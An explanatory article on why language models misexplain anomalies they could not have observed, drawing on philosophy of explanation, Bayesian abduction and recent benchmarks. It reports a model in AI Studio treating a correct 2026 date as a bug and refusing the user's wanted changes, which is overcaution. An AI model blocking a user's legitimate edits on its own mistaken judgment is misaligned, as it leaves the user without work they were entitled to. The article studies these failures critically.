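# How language models explain unusual events they could not have observed

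## What goes wrong when a model explains an event it never saw

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, why something happened, such as why a file carries an odd date or why the sky has turned a strange colour. Such questions usually concern an anomaly, an observed event that departs from what normally happens in that setting. Models often answer even when their training text contains nothing about the cause of the event, though it may contain a great deal about similar events. The cause may have arisen after the company finished gathering the training text, or it may lie in a place, machine or company record that the model cannot inspect.

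*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user's exchange with the model on 3 April 2025. The user was working on a script with the model's help, and the script's output carried dates from 2025. In the notes it writes before its answer, the model called these dates "likely just a system clock issue on the user's machine". When the user told it the date, the model's notes listed four possible reasons: a typo (rated most likely), an honest mistake about the year, a test of the model, or a computer with the wrong date. The list left out the true reason, that the model's own idea of the date was a year old. The reply gave the date as 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock and calendar data". Another forum member pointed out that language models have no system clock.

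A wrong clock is the typical explanation for files with dates in the future, meaning the usual cause of such files, whether or not it is the cause here. It's a sensible first guess, and if the dates had been from 2035, it would very probably have been right. But these dates were correct, and they looked odd only because the model assumed the year was 2024. Even its training data extended past 2024. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page for developers both give January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

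The same problem still occurred nine months later. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, forum member raoul (2026) described giving a picture of a log with a 2026 date to a model in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not accept the changes raoul wanted.

### An orange sky at noon

A simpler case makes the possible mistakes easier to tell apart. Suppose a language model's training data ends in June 2020, and at noon on 9 September 2020 somebody in San Francisco tells the model that the sky is orange and asks why. The sky really was orange that day, but the model and its answers are hypothetical.

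Smoke from wildfires darkened much of the West Coast that Wednesday. *Massive smoke clouds from wildfires darken skies over California, Oregon and Washington* (2020), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes street lights on at midday and temperatures in the 60s Fahrenheit where 90 degrees had been forecast. Ralph Borrmann, a spokesman for the region's air quality agency, said the sky looked orange because smoke particles above a layer of fog scattered the blue light and let only yellow, orange and red reach the ground. The time of day is also clear, because the photographs of surfers under a red-orange sky in KQED's *People are Surfing Under Smoky Orange Skies in San Francisco* (2020) were taken at noon.

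The model might explain that the sky looks orange when the sun is low because the light crosses more air, which scatters the blue away. This is true, and it is the typical explanation of an orange sky. But at noon in San Francisco in early September, the sun is more than fifty degrees above the horizon. Its light takes a much shorter path through the air, so this explanation implies a blue sky, not the orange one the user reported. The answer would have been reasonable if the question had not included the word "noon". In *An Unforgettable Day*, Lydia Bird recalls waking that morning to a deep orange sky and assuming that it was sunrise. Then Bird's phone showed 9:16, and the colour visible from the window was plainly not confined to the east, so Bird gave up the sunrise theory at once. The word "noon" gave the model similar evidence against a low sun, but the model did not use it.

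The model might instead deny the report. It might answer that the sky over San Francisco isn't orange at noon, so the user is probably looking at a filtered photograph or a camera fault. This answer rules out a low sun as the cause, but it rejects the observation rather than the assumption that the day is a normal one. Models have rejected real news in much the same way. Cameras did have problems that day, but the complaint in the Associated Press story was that phones failed to capture the golden hues accurately, not that they had added them.

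Or the model might answer that the smoke comes from the Cedar Ridge Fire (a name made up for this example), which broke out yesterday in the hills above Santa Rosa. This answer gets the kind of cause right, smoke in the air, but invents the fire that produced it. It may be the hardest of these answers for the user to catch, because the part they can check by looking at the sky is correct. It could also do the most damage, if it sends somebody to look up evacuation orders for the wrong county. The model could not have known the right name, because lightning started the big northern California fires in mid-August, about two months after its data ended.

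Even people with satellite images did not agree on which fire produced the smoke. On the day itself, the television meteorologist Mike Nicco (2020), in *Why does smoke turn the sky orange?*, credited the Bear Fire in Butte County. A day later, Local News Matters (2020) attributed the smoke to the August Complex, a group of fires in the Coast Range, across the Sacramento Valley from the Bear Fire. The same day, Nicco (2020), in *NOAA Satellite images show thick smoke drifting from Oregon*, presented images of smoke coming down from the north. All three accounts attributed the orange sky to smoke, and they can all be partly right about its source, since smoke from several fires mixes. A model that confidently named a single fire, even a real one, would have claimed more than the evidence could support.

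A good answer might read like this:

> The sun is too high at noon to turn the sky orange. The most likely cause is a thick layer of smoke high in the air, which in northern California in September probably comes from wildfires, possibly a long way off. I can't tell you which fire, because my training data stops in June 2020 and the fire probably started after that. The Bay Area Air Quality Management District and the National Weather Service will have current information, and Cal Fire, the state fire agency, lists active fires.

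The answer doesn't require knowledge of September 2020. Training data up to June of that year could have included reports from 2018, when smoke from the fire that devastated the town of Paradise choked the Bay Area and led to 14 consecutive days of pollution alerts. It could also have included explanations of how smoke filters light. The answer is firm about the kind of cause because such data supports it, but doesn't identify the particular cause because the model has no evidence for one.

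The words "high in the air" and "a long way off" matter too. The user could fairly object that there was no smell of smoke. The Associated Press story mentions little scent and no unhealthy readings on the air quality index, because the fog lay between the smoke and the ground. Looking around for flames would not have helped either. Mill Valley, just north of San Francisco, was under the same glowing sky and, according to National Geographic (2020), was more than 150 miles from the Bear Fire. If the answer had said to expect a smell or a nearby fire, the user would have had a bad reason to doubt a correct explanation.

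### What a model has to work with

A company makes a language model by training it on an enormous amount of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. When training ends, the company fixes the parameters. A member of Google's forum wrote that "Time stops when the model training concludes" in the thread *Time craziness from the past*.

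A model's training cutoff can mean either the date its training data ends or the date after which the data contains too little to rely on. The second date can be earlier because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the data contains relatively little about the months just before it ends. Anthropic publishes both dates for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data. The comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the last date for which the model can be expected to know events well.

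Every model in use is past its cutoff, and the gap grows the longer people use it. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 and promises not to retire it before 1 September 2027, when its data will be fourteen months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Newer models can have later cutoffs, but the gap remains. Anthropic's line-up that includes Claude Fable 5.2 still has cutoffs in June 2026.

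A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can recall without being shown anything. The name comes from the model's parameters, which are the only place this knowledge exists, since the model has no copy of its training text to consult. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research tools for non-experts, includes a quiz question about this. The correct option is that the model generated its answer from patterns in its training, and that the answer matched a true fact although "nothing was looked up".

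The context is the text a model is given while answering. It includes the user's message, the earlier conversation, any attached files and any instructions from the company running the service, which may or may not state today's date. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 555,000 words. In the Gemini case, the script's output put the true year in the context from the start, but the model relied on its parametric knowledge instead.

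Retrieval means fetching documents, for example by web search, and placing them in the context. Developers can add it to a model or leave it off. OpenAI lists web search as a supported tool for GPT-6 Astra, and Google lists search as a supported feature of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One contributor to the April 2025 thread found that Gemini's ordinary web version gave the right date while the AI Studio version kept giving May 2024. Another explained that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user switches some on.

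In the orange sky example, the context contains the place, the hour and the colour. The fact that smoke removes blue light is part of the model's parametric knowledge. The name of the fire is in neither the context nor the parametric knowledge, and only retrieval could add it to the context.

### Why a cause can be out of reach

The fire caused the event, but it happened too recently for the model to know about it without search. This is the mildest form of the problem, because someone usually writes about a public event within hours, and a model with search can then read the account.

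Some causes are too local or private to find by searching, because nobody wrote them down or because they appear only in a message or company file that no search engine covers. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models explain such events, using phone and self-report data from American college students. They picked days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They gave the readings to three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) and asked what may have caused the unusual day. Readings like these can show that a student slept badly, but they seldom show why. The models routinely supplied a reason anyway, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

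Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked all 14,922 explanations against sixteen yes-or-no questions about whether they went further than the evidence. When the researchers asked only for an explanation, the average answer failed slightly more than two of the sixteen. Questions about unsupported causes had the highest failure rates, between 30 and 39 per cent depending on the dataset, while the models almost never got the order of events wrong. More data did not reliably help. In the dataset with the students' own calendars and deadlines, the average number of failures stayed flat however much data the models saw, perhaps because a deadline makes stress a plausible explanation without showing that it is the right one. Telling the models to keep to the evidence and admit gaps lowered the average number of failures by 37 to 42 per cent overall, but by only 6 to 18 per cent for Qwen.

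This measure is strict and somewhat rough. Two of the researchers read the same 100 explanations and agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether there was any overreach. The judge was also told to ignore outside knowledge, so even "this may reflect stress" could count as a fault. The good answer about the orange sky might also fail by that standard, since the user never mentioned smoke. But the observation narrows down the cause more in that case, because very few things turn a noon sky orange, whereas a student can have a bad night for many reasons.

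The cause of an event can also be inside a computer system, where a record of it may exist but be unavailable to the model. Companies increasingly run models in long automated workflows in which they call the same tool repeatedly, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examines how models explain the tool's rare failures. A model may receive an error when a call fails but have no access to the machine where it failed.

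Sometimes the hidden system is the model's own deployment, the software through which a company runs it. Contributors to the April 2025 thread disagreed about why Gemini had the date wrong. One was sure that AI Studio had supplied the current date until a few days earlier and that this feed had broken. Others replied that a model without tools has no source for the current date, and that the behaviour was normal. Gemini could not have settled the argument, because its context would lack a date in either case. The "internal system clock" it mentioned was an invented cause, like the Cedar Ridge Fire.

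Such answers waste users' effort. Another contributor to the thread described asking a model for help with a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The user repeatedly got the answer that the environment had the wrong date, and went looking for a date fault that did not exist. People are more likely to be misled this way if they assume that the model has checked. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained a model's wrong outputs before and after training a small model themselves. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model "searches the web", fell from 37 to 10.

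## What a correct answer requires

An explanation can be true and still not answer the user's question. A low sun turns skies orange, and computer clocks go wrong, but neither fact may explain the event the user asked about. Working out what people want to know when they ask why something happened makes it easier to see what such an answer lacks.

### What the user is asking

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that the asker wants to know why one thing happened and not another. The outcome the asker expected instead is the foil, and the asker seldom states it. When Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied "because that's where the money is". The asker wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead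 of other places, so his answer was correct for the wrong foil. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a broader term, the contrast class, for the actual outcome and all the alternatives the asker has in mind.

The same event can need different explanations for different foils. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. An Indian farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for failing to store enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of stores explains why India has one and other countries do not.

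Lipton's account of what makes these explanations work starts from how people look for causes in an experiment, by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. Suppose Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith fell ill and Jones didn't. On this view, explaining a contrast requires citing a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

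Lipton prefers this to a weaker condition from the philosopher David Lewis, which requires only a cause of the event that would not have caused the foil. Smith's syphilis meets Lewis's condition even if Jones has syphilis too, because Smith's infection would not have caused Jones's paresis. Today's noon sun would also meet it, because it could not have lit yesterday's sky.

When a user reports an anomaly, the foil is usually the normal outcome, so the relevant comparison is with normal days. On Lipton's account, a factor that was equally present on normal days cannot explain why today was different. At noon on 9 September 2020, the sun stood as high over San Francisco as it had on the same date in earlier years, and the air scattered blue light as it always does. Neither fact can explain why this noon was orange when others were blue. Thick smoke could, because most days have none. A low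 sun explains a different contrast, between an orange evening sky and a blue noon sky.

The word "equally" matters in this test. Traffic is heavy every weekday, but unusually heavy traffic can still explain why a bus is late. The difference can also be something missing, such as a nightly backup that did not run. And a normal factor can belong in the full account without explaining the anomaly. The fog over San Francisco explains why people smelled so little smoke, but not why the sky looked so different from the sky on other foggy days.

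Something can pass the test without being the cause, because any two days differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the colour of the sky. Lipton also concedes that an event and its foil usually differ in more than one real cause, and his account does not settle which to cite.

People seem to apply something like this test without studying philosophy. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed that people identify a cause by looking for an abnormal condition, and supported the proposal with two experiments. For example, oxygen is present at every fire, but people normally say that the spark caused it. The leading psychological theories of the time held instead that people notice what regularly goes along with an effect. *Attribution in conversational context* reports later experiments that also favoured the abnormal-condition account. In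 *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) added that explanations have to follow the ordinary rules of conversation, so they should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. A sentence about sunsets can be true and clear but irrelevant to somebody who has just said that it is noon.

A correct answer depends on working out the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people do this, using five short scenarios with three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. In one version only Frank wants cooler air, while in another Sally wants it too and the air conditioning would work better than the window. The researchers divided 200 people in the United States into four groups. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose whether the asker meant why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it at all,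 or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

The other groups judged the alternatives without seeing the question. One group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another learned what she did and picked the alternative closest to it. A third picked what could have happened instead, which the researchers call hindsight expectation. Hindsight expectation best predicted the foil. Its correlation with the choices of the group that saw the question was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

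Hindsight differs from a forecast because the event itself is informative. Once Sally has opened the window, a reader may infer that she was hot as well, and then wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning. The two kinds of judgment were still strongly correlated (0.86), so their effects are hard to separate. But a second statistical analysis also ranked hindsight first, and forecasts did worse in it than treating the three options as equally likely.

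Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times. Hindsight judgments accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in people's choices of foil, but only 37 per cent for GPT-5.2, 31 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, 16 per cent for Mistral-7B and 3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. In the second analysis, no model's judgments predicted its choices better than assuming that all the options were equally likely. Still, Llama's favourite foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 vignettes and GPT-5.2's in 10. Qwen's matched in only 5, the average expected from random picking.

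These results may understate what models can do. The researchers made the models reply with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning, and GPT-5.2 dates from 2025. The vignettes were also about people's deliberate acts, which often have several plausible foils, whereas the foil for an anomaly is usually more obvious. Even so, the researchers suggest that users may need to state the foil, which is easy to do. For example, "Why is the sky orange at noon, when it's normally blue?" is less likely to get an answer about sunsets.

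### Weighing the possible causes

The normal-day test removes bad explanations but may leave several good ones. Choosing among them takes abduction, which is inference from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term. In a 1903 lecture manuscript, transcribed on the website FromThePage, he describes how a surprise upsets our habits of thinking and makes us want a new idea that connects the event with past experience.

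The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out Peirce's schema. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect A. Thick smoke, unlike ordinary sunlight, would make an orange sky at noon a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect smoke.

The conclusion is only a suspicion, and the schema has two well-known gaps, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958. First, the hypothesis already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the reasoning starts. A model that never considers smoke cannot reach it this way. Second, many hypotheses could make the same fact a matter of course. Desert dust would turn a noon sky orange, and volcanic ash might too, but the schema doesn't account for how common each is.

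Bayes' rule does. It combines each hypothesis's prior, how probable the hypothesis is before the observation, with its likelihood, how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two for each hypothesis, then divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The result for a hypothesis H, given an observation E, is its posterior probability:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [the sum of P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) over all the hypotheses Hⱼ]

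The orange sky can serve as an example, with illustrative numbers. Suppose the model first uses only the fact that the sky is orange, not the hour. Most orange skies come from a low sun, so that hypothesis gets a prior of 0.95. Smoke or dust gets 0.04, and the catch-all hypothesis, that the cause is something else, gets 0.01.

The model next updates on the word "noon". A low sun almost never accounts for an orange sky at noon, so the likelihood of "noon" under that hypothesis is 0.0001. It is above zero because the user might have mistyped the time. Smoke can colour the sky at any hour, and perhaps one report of a smoky orange sky in twenty comes at about noon, so the likelihood under smoke is 0.05. The catch-all's likelihood, 0.02, is little better than a guess.

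| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "noon" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 4% | 2% |
| Smoke or dust | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 87% | 49% |
| Catch-all | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 9% | 49% |

Before the time of day is considered, a low sun is more probable than smoke by about 24 to 1. But "noon" is 500 times more probable under smoke than under a low sun, so smoke becomes the more probable explanation by about 21 to 1. A model that still offers the typical explanation is answering as if only the priors counted. The calculation assumes that the sky really is orange. To allow for a mistaken report, the model would need to add hypotheses such as a faulty camera, each with its own prior and likelihood.

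### Why the particular cause stays unknown

The 87 per cent is the combined probability of all sources of smoke or dust. Suppose the model can list twenty places where a fire could have sent smoke over San Francisco, all equally probable and together accounting for the whole 87 per cent. Each then has a probability of about 4 per cent, so an answer that named one of them would be no more likely to be correct than one that named the low sun.

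The colour of the sky cannot show which fire the smoke came from, because smoke from any of them would look much the same from below. Wesley Salmon (1990) shows in *The Appraisal of Theories* that when two hypotheses both make the evidence certain, the ratio of their probabilities is unchanged. A satellite image or a news report could show which fire was burning, since its content would depend on the fire. The colour of the sky at noon can still help to distinguish smoke from a low sun, because the two explanations predict different skies at that hour.

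Detail can make an explanation look better while making it less probable. If a fire broke out above Santa Rosa yesterday and a north wind carried its smoke over the fog, an orange sky might be almost certain. But every part of that story has to be true. In a longer paper on the same subject, Salmon calls such additions "plausible scenarios". They raise the likelihood, but the argument then depends on whether the addition has a believable prior.

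An added detail can be right even when there is no evidence for it. Followers of Copernicus held that the Earth goes round the sun, which should make the stars seem to shift over the year. The best observers could see no shift, and the Copernicans explained this by supposing that the stars were enormously far away. They had little other reason to believe this at the time, but it later turned out to be true. The Cedar Ridge Fire could in principle be real too, but the model has no more evidence for it than for any other fire it might make up.

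How specific an answer can be therefore depends on the case. In northern California in September, the season and region make wildfire smoke much more probable than desert dust, so the model can name smoke as the likely cause instead of saying "smoke or dust". For a student who slept badly, the model may have to be less specific, because the phone's readings may not show even what kind of cause was responsible.

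### Causes that are not on the list

The last column of the table shows that the probability of smoke depends heavily on the catch-all's likelihood, a number for which there is no good evidence. If that likelihood is 0.2 instead of 0.02, the catch-all and smoke are equally probable, at about 49 per cent each. If it is 1, the probability of smoke falls to about 17 per cent, and if it is 0, the probability rises to about 95 per cent.

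Likelihoods are easiest to set when a hypothesis determines what will happen. Titelbaum (2024) notes in *Alternatives to Bayesianism* that the likelihood is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees an experiment's result and 0 if it rules that result out. Past cases can also help. A model could in principle estimate from old reports how often smoke turns the sky orange at midday. The hypothesis "something else" doesn't determine what will happen, and it has no past cases from which to estimate a likelihood.

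In a 1962 discussion, partly reprinted in the blog post *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage said that anybody can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else" at the bottom. He admitted that the probability of the data under "something else" would be very vague, but thought that the hypothesis itself would usually have a very small probability. George Barnard asked in reply how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows, because a hypothesis has to be well defined before it gives a probability to anything.

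Salmon borrows the term "catchall" from a 1970 paper by the philosopher Abner Shimony. The catchall covers every hypothesis that people are not taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of yet. Some of these would make the evidence certain, but that doesn't determine how probable the evidence is under the catchall as a whole. Salmon calls the question of that probability "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. A model explaining a recent event has a more modest version of the same problem, because it would have to guess the news since its training cutoff.

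Van Fraassen objected to abduction itself because such lists are incomplete. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* presents his objection as the worry that all the explanations people have come up with so far may be false (a "bad lot"). Abduction will then lead to a false conclusion, however good people are at picking the best explanation. Kyle Stanford's related problem of unconceived alternatives relies on history. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that their successors came to accept, so present scientists may be failing in the same way.

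*Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (Shaffer, 2021) argues that the bad lot objection works only if the truth is always more likely to be missing from the explanations considered than to be among them, which would be a very strong claim. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) had already defended a more modest reading, in which the best available explanation is a good guide to the truth only if the truth is probably among the explanations considered, and people who rely on abduction should give some reason to think that it is.

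Even the modest reading causes trouble for language models. Scientists can hope that training and experience will lead them towards the right hypotheses, but a model that lists particular causes from its parametric knowledge cannot include one that arose after its training data ended. Completing the list doesn't require a discovery, since the missing cause may be a fire that everyone in San Francisco with a newspaper already knows about.

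One could avoid the objection by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. Either smoke caused the orange sky or it did not, so no possibility is left out. Lipton suggested something like this, and Dellsén uses a burglary to show the problem with it. Someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a break-in" explains all of this better than "there was no break-in", which explains none of it. But any other hypothesis that explained the scene would also beat its negation, for the same reason. With the orange sky, "a camera filter caused it" would beat "no camera filter caused it" just as easily as the smoke hypothesis would beat its own negation.

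The philosopher Jonah Schupbach answered that abduction isn't to blame for a poor list of explanations, since a way of reasoning only has to make good use of what people give it. That may be a fair defence of abduction, but it doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, rejects the idea that believing an explanation requires comparing it with rivals. An explanation would then have to be good enough by some standard of its own, and the low sun example shows how easily a familiar explanation can seem to meet such a standard.

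#### Comparing only the stated causes

Salmon's own solution is to leave the catch-all out. Bayes' rule divides every posterior by the same total, so when one posterior is divided by another, the total cancels:

P(H₁ | E) ÷ P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁)] ÷ [P(H₂) × P(E | H₂)]

The catch-all appears only in the total, so it disappears too. In the orange sky example, smoke is favored over the low sun by about 21 to 1 whether the catch-all's likelihood is 0.02, 0.2 or anything else. That ratio is all a model needs to reject the typical explanation, but it is only a comparison. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, makes the same point about abduction in general, that being the best on a list does not make a hypothesis good.

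Evidence can strongly favour one explanation over the others considered even when the list of explanations is poor. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine an inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five test positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one, so the evidence favours carelessness by more than three million to one. With equal priors and no other hypotheses, the inspector would be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen was careless.

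But five infected dishes out of five would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen. The inspector therefore considers whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. The reason to consider another hypothesis is that both original ones made this result very improbable and other results much more likely. A low likelihood isn't always such a reason. "Noon" has a likelihood of only 0.05 under smoke because people can report a smoky sky at many other hours, and no other hour would have been much more likely under smoke.

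Real science has produced similar cases. In the nineteenth century, David Brewster found that some gases block light of one precise colour but let almost identical colours through. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory could explain this, though one could still have come out ahead in a comparison between them. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis that neither theory was right looked very strong by then, and the explanation had to wait for a new physics of atoms.

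The statistician Dennis Lindley, who was in the discussion with Savage and Barnard, was content to give probabilities that hold only if the cause is on the list. If somebody thought of a brilliant new hypothesis later, it could be added then. In the example, smoke has a probability of about 95 per cent if the cause is either smoke or a low sun. Lindley wrote the probability of everything else as ε, a letter mathematicians usually keep for tiny quantities. Barnard said that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance" and pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

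Barnard also objected that conditional probabilities from different lists are not comparable. If a model gives 95 per cent for the cause of an orange sky and 95 per cent for the cause of a bad night's sleep, the first list may cover nearly all the real possibilities while the second covers only a few. Users usually see the number without the list, so they may not notice the difference.

#### Keeping some probability in reserve

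The alternative is to keep the catch-all and give it a share of the probability. Shimony thought the share should be fairly large, because science is difficult and the right theory has often been one nobody had yet proposed, but he did not put a number on it. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow this advice by writing the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown quantities in the equations. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. A model with web search could do something similar when it finds a report of a fire it had never heard of.

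This approach makes the unknown quantities explicit, but the answer still depends on them. The model can calculate that smoke is 21 times as probable as a low sun, but not how probable smoke is. It therefore has no exact point at which to switch from "probably smoke" to "I don't know".

Salmon treats priors as rough estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. A developer could go further by collecting old anomalies whose causes are now known, having a model list possible causes for each, and counting how often the true cause was missing. That frequency would directly estimate the posterior of the catch-all, the hypothesis that the cause is something not listed, without requiring its likelihood. The estimate might not carry over to a new sort of anomaly, though. The point at which the model should abstain would also depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which a company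 can build into its training rewards.

Even without such a count, the size of the reserve should depend on what the list contains. Savage said that adding "something else" works well as long as one can believe in good faith that it is rather improbable. A model with data up to June 2020 could meet this condition if it listed kinds of cause, because new ways of turning a sky orange seldom appear in three months. If it listed particular fires, the list would include none of those burning that September, so nearly all the probability of wildfires would have to go to fires not on the list.

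Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, takes a compatible position by restricting when people may use abduction. They must have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring the best one, which usually means waiting until an inquiry is well advanced. By that standard, a model can infer smoke from an orange noon sky, because scientists worked out long ago what can colour the sky, but it can't yet infer which fire is responsible. It is still unclear what "easily available" should mean for a language model. Anyone who could read the news on 9 September 2020 could easily find the fire's name, but a model without search could not. To apply Davey's rule, the model would have to recognise that people could have explanations it lacks.

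## How well language models infer causes from surprising observations

A model that attributes an orange sky at noon to a low sun may have failed to generate smoke as an explanation, or may have generated it and still selected the sun. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction between hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection to organise a survey of more than sixty papers on abduction in language models. The split comes from Lipton, who described abduction as making a short list of plausible explanations and then picking the best. A test of selection includes the true cause among the options it gives the model, which someone asking about a strange sky doesn't do.

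### Choosing an explanation and producing one

In abductive NLI (natural language inference), a well-known test, a model reads two observations and chooses which of two sentences better explains how the first led to the second. In one item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The possible explanations are that they went bicycling at the lake or that they did not have time to do anything. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose the bicycle ride, which would leave people wanting a rest, and rejected the other explanation because somebody with a day off has time.

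When Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, the best model chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. Some newer models have closed the gap. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on fifty of the items. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93.3 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, scored 65.3 per cent when it answered directly. The items have been public for six years, so some of these models may have seen them in training.

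Models did much worse when they had to write an explanation than when they had to select one. On the same stories, the average score fell from 84.5 to 38.2 per cent. On e-CARE, a set of everyday causal questions, it fell from 82.8 to 47.5 per cent.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model that guesses between two sentences is right half the time, whereas a written explanation counts as correct only if another model, gpt-oss-120b, judges that it matches a reference explanation. A different but equally good explanation could be marked wrong. The researchers read random samples of the judge's verdicts and revised its instructions, but did not systematically measure how often it was right.

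UNcommonsense, a test from 2023, is closer to the problem of explaining anomalies. The model reads about a situation with an unlikely outcome and must write an explanation that would make the outcome more likely. For example, smoke would be an acceptable explanation for an orange sky at noon, but a sunset would not.

In the AbductionBench runs, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7 per cent on UNcommonsense, Gemini-3.8-Flash 71.3 and Qwen-3.5-2B 34.7, all answering directly. The average over all models was 60.7 per cent, well above the 38.2 per cent for writing explanations of the ordinary stories. So an unusual outcome isn't by itself too hard for current models to explain. It may even help by ruling out most explanations, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the two tests have different reference answers. The wording of the task also makes clear that the outcome is unusual and should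 be taken as true, while a user's question may leave either point unclear.

### First guesses that survive the evidence

People often describe an unusual event one detail at a time. A user might first mention an orange sky, then the time of day, then the lack of any smell. A model that answered "sunset" after the first message should change its answer if the time in the second message rules out sunset.

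AbductionBench includes a test built from real cyberattack cases. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as an attacker's motives, techniques and past incidents. The model receives a few pieces at a time over four to six turns and names the group responsible after each turn. It keeps all the earlier evidence but can't request more evidence.

In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs (fifty cases for each of eight models), the model named the same group at every turn. The published accuracies imply that about 326 runs began with the wrong group, and only 7 of those ended with the right one. Two runs went from right to wrong. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy rose from 40 to 44 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, and did not change for the other six models. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its runs but never reached the right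 group.

Missing knowledge may explain some of this. A model that lacks information about which group uses a technique has no better name to switch to, however well it processes the new evidence. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, and the models might revise their answers more with reasoning on. They ran each case only once.

Gevers and Daelemans, in *Do You Get the Hint?*, found a similar weakness in a task that needs no specialist knowledge, the board game Concept, in which players guess a word from a series of hints. People succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but none of the state-of-the-art models tested succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. The models had trouble correcting their first hypotheses when new hints arrived and working out what the other players meant by their hints.

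Salimi and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before correct and incorrect answers, which gives some idea of how models settle on a first guess. In reasoning that led to incorrect answers, models more often made claims that they later contradicted without acknowledging the contradiction. These claims appeared from the first steps, before the model had proposed its final answer. Models also used fewer of the observations when they answered incorrectly, 61 per cent on average against 72 per cent for correct answers.

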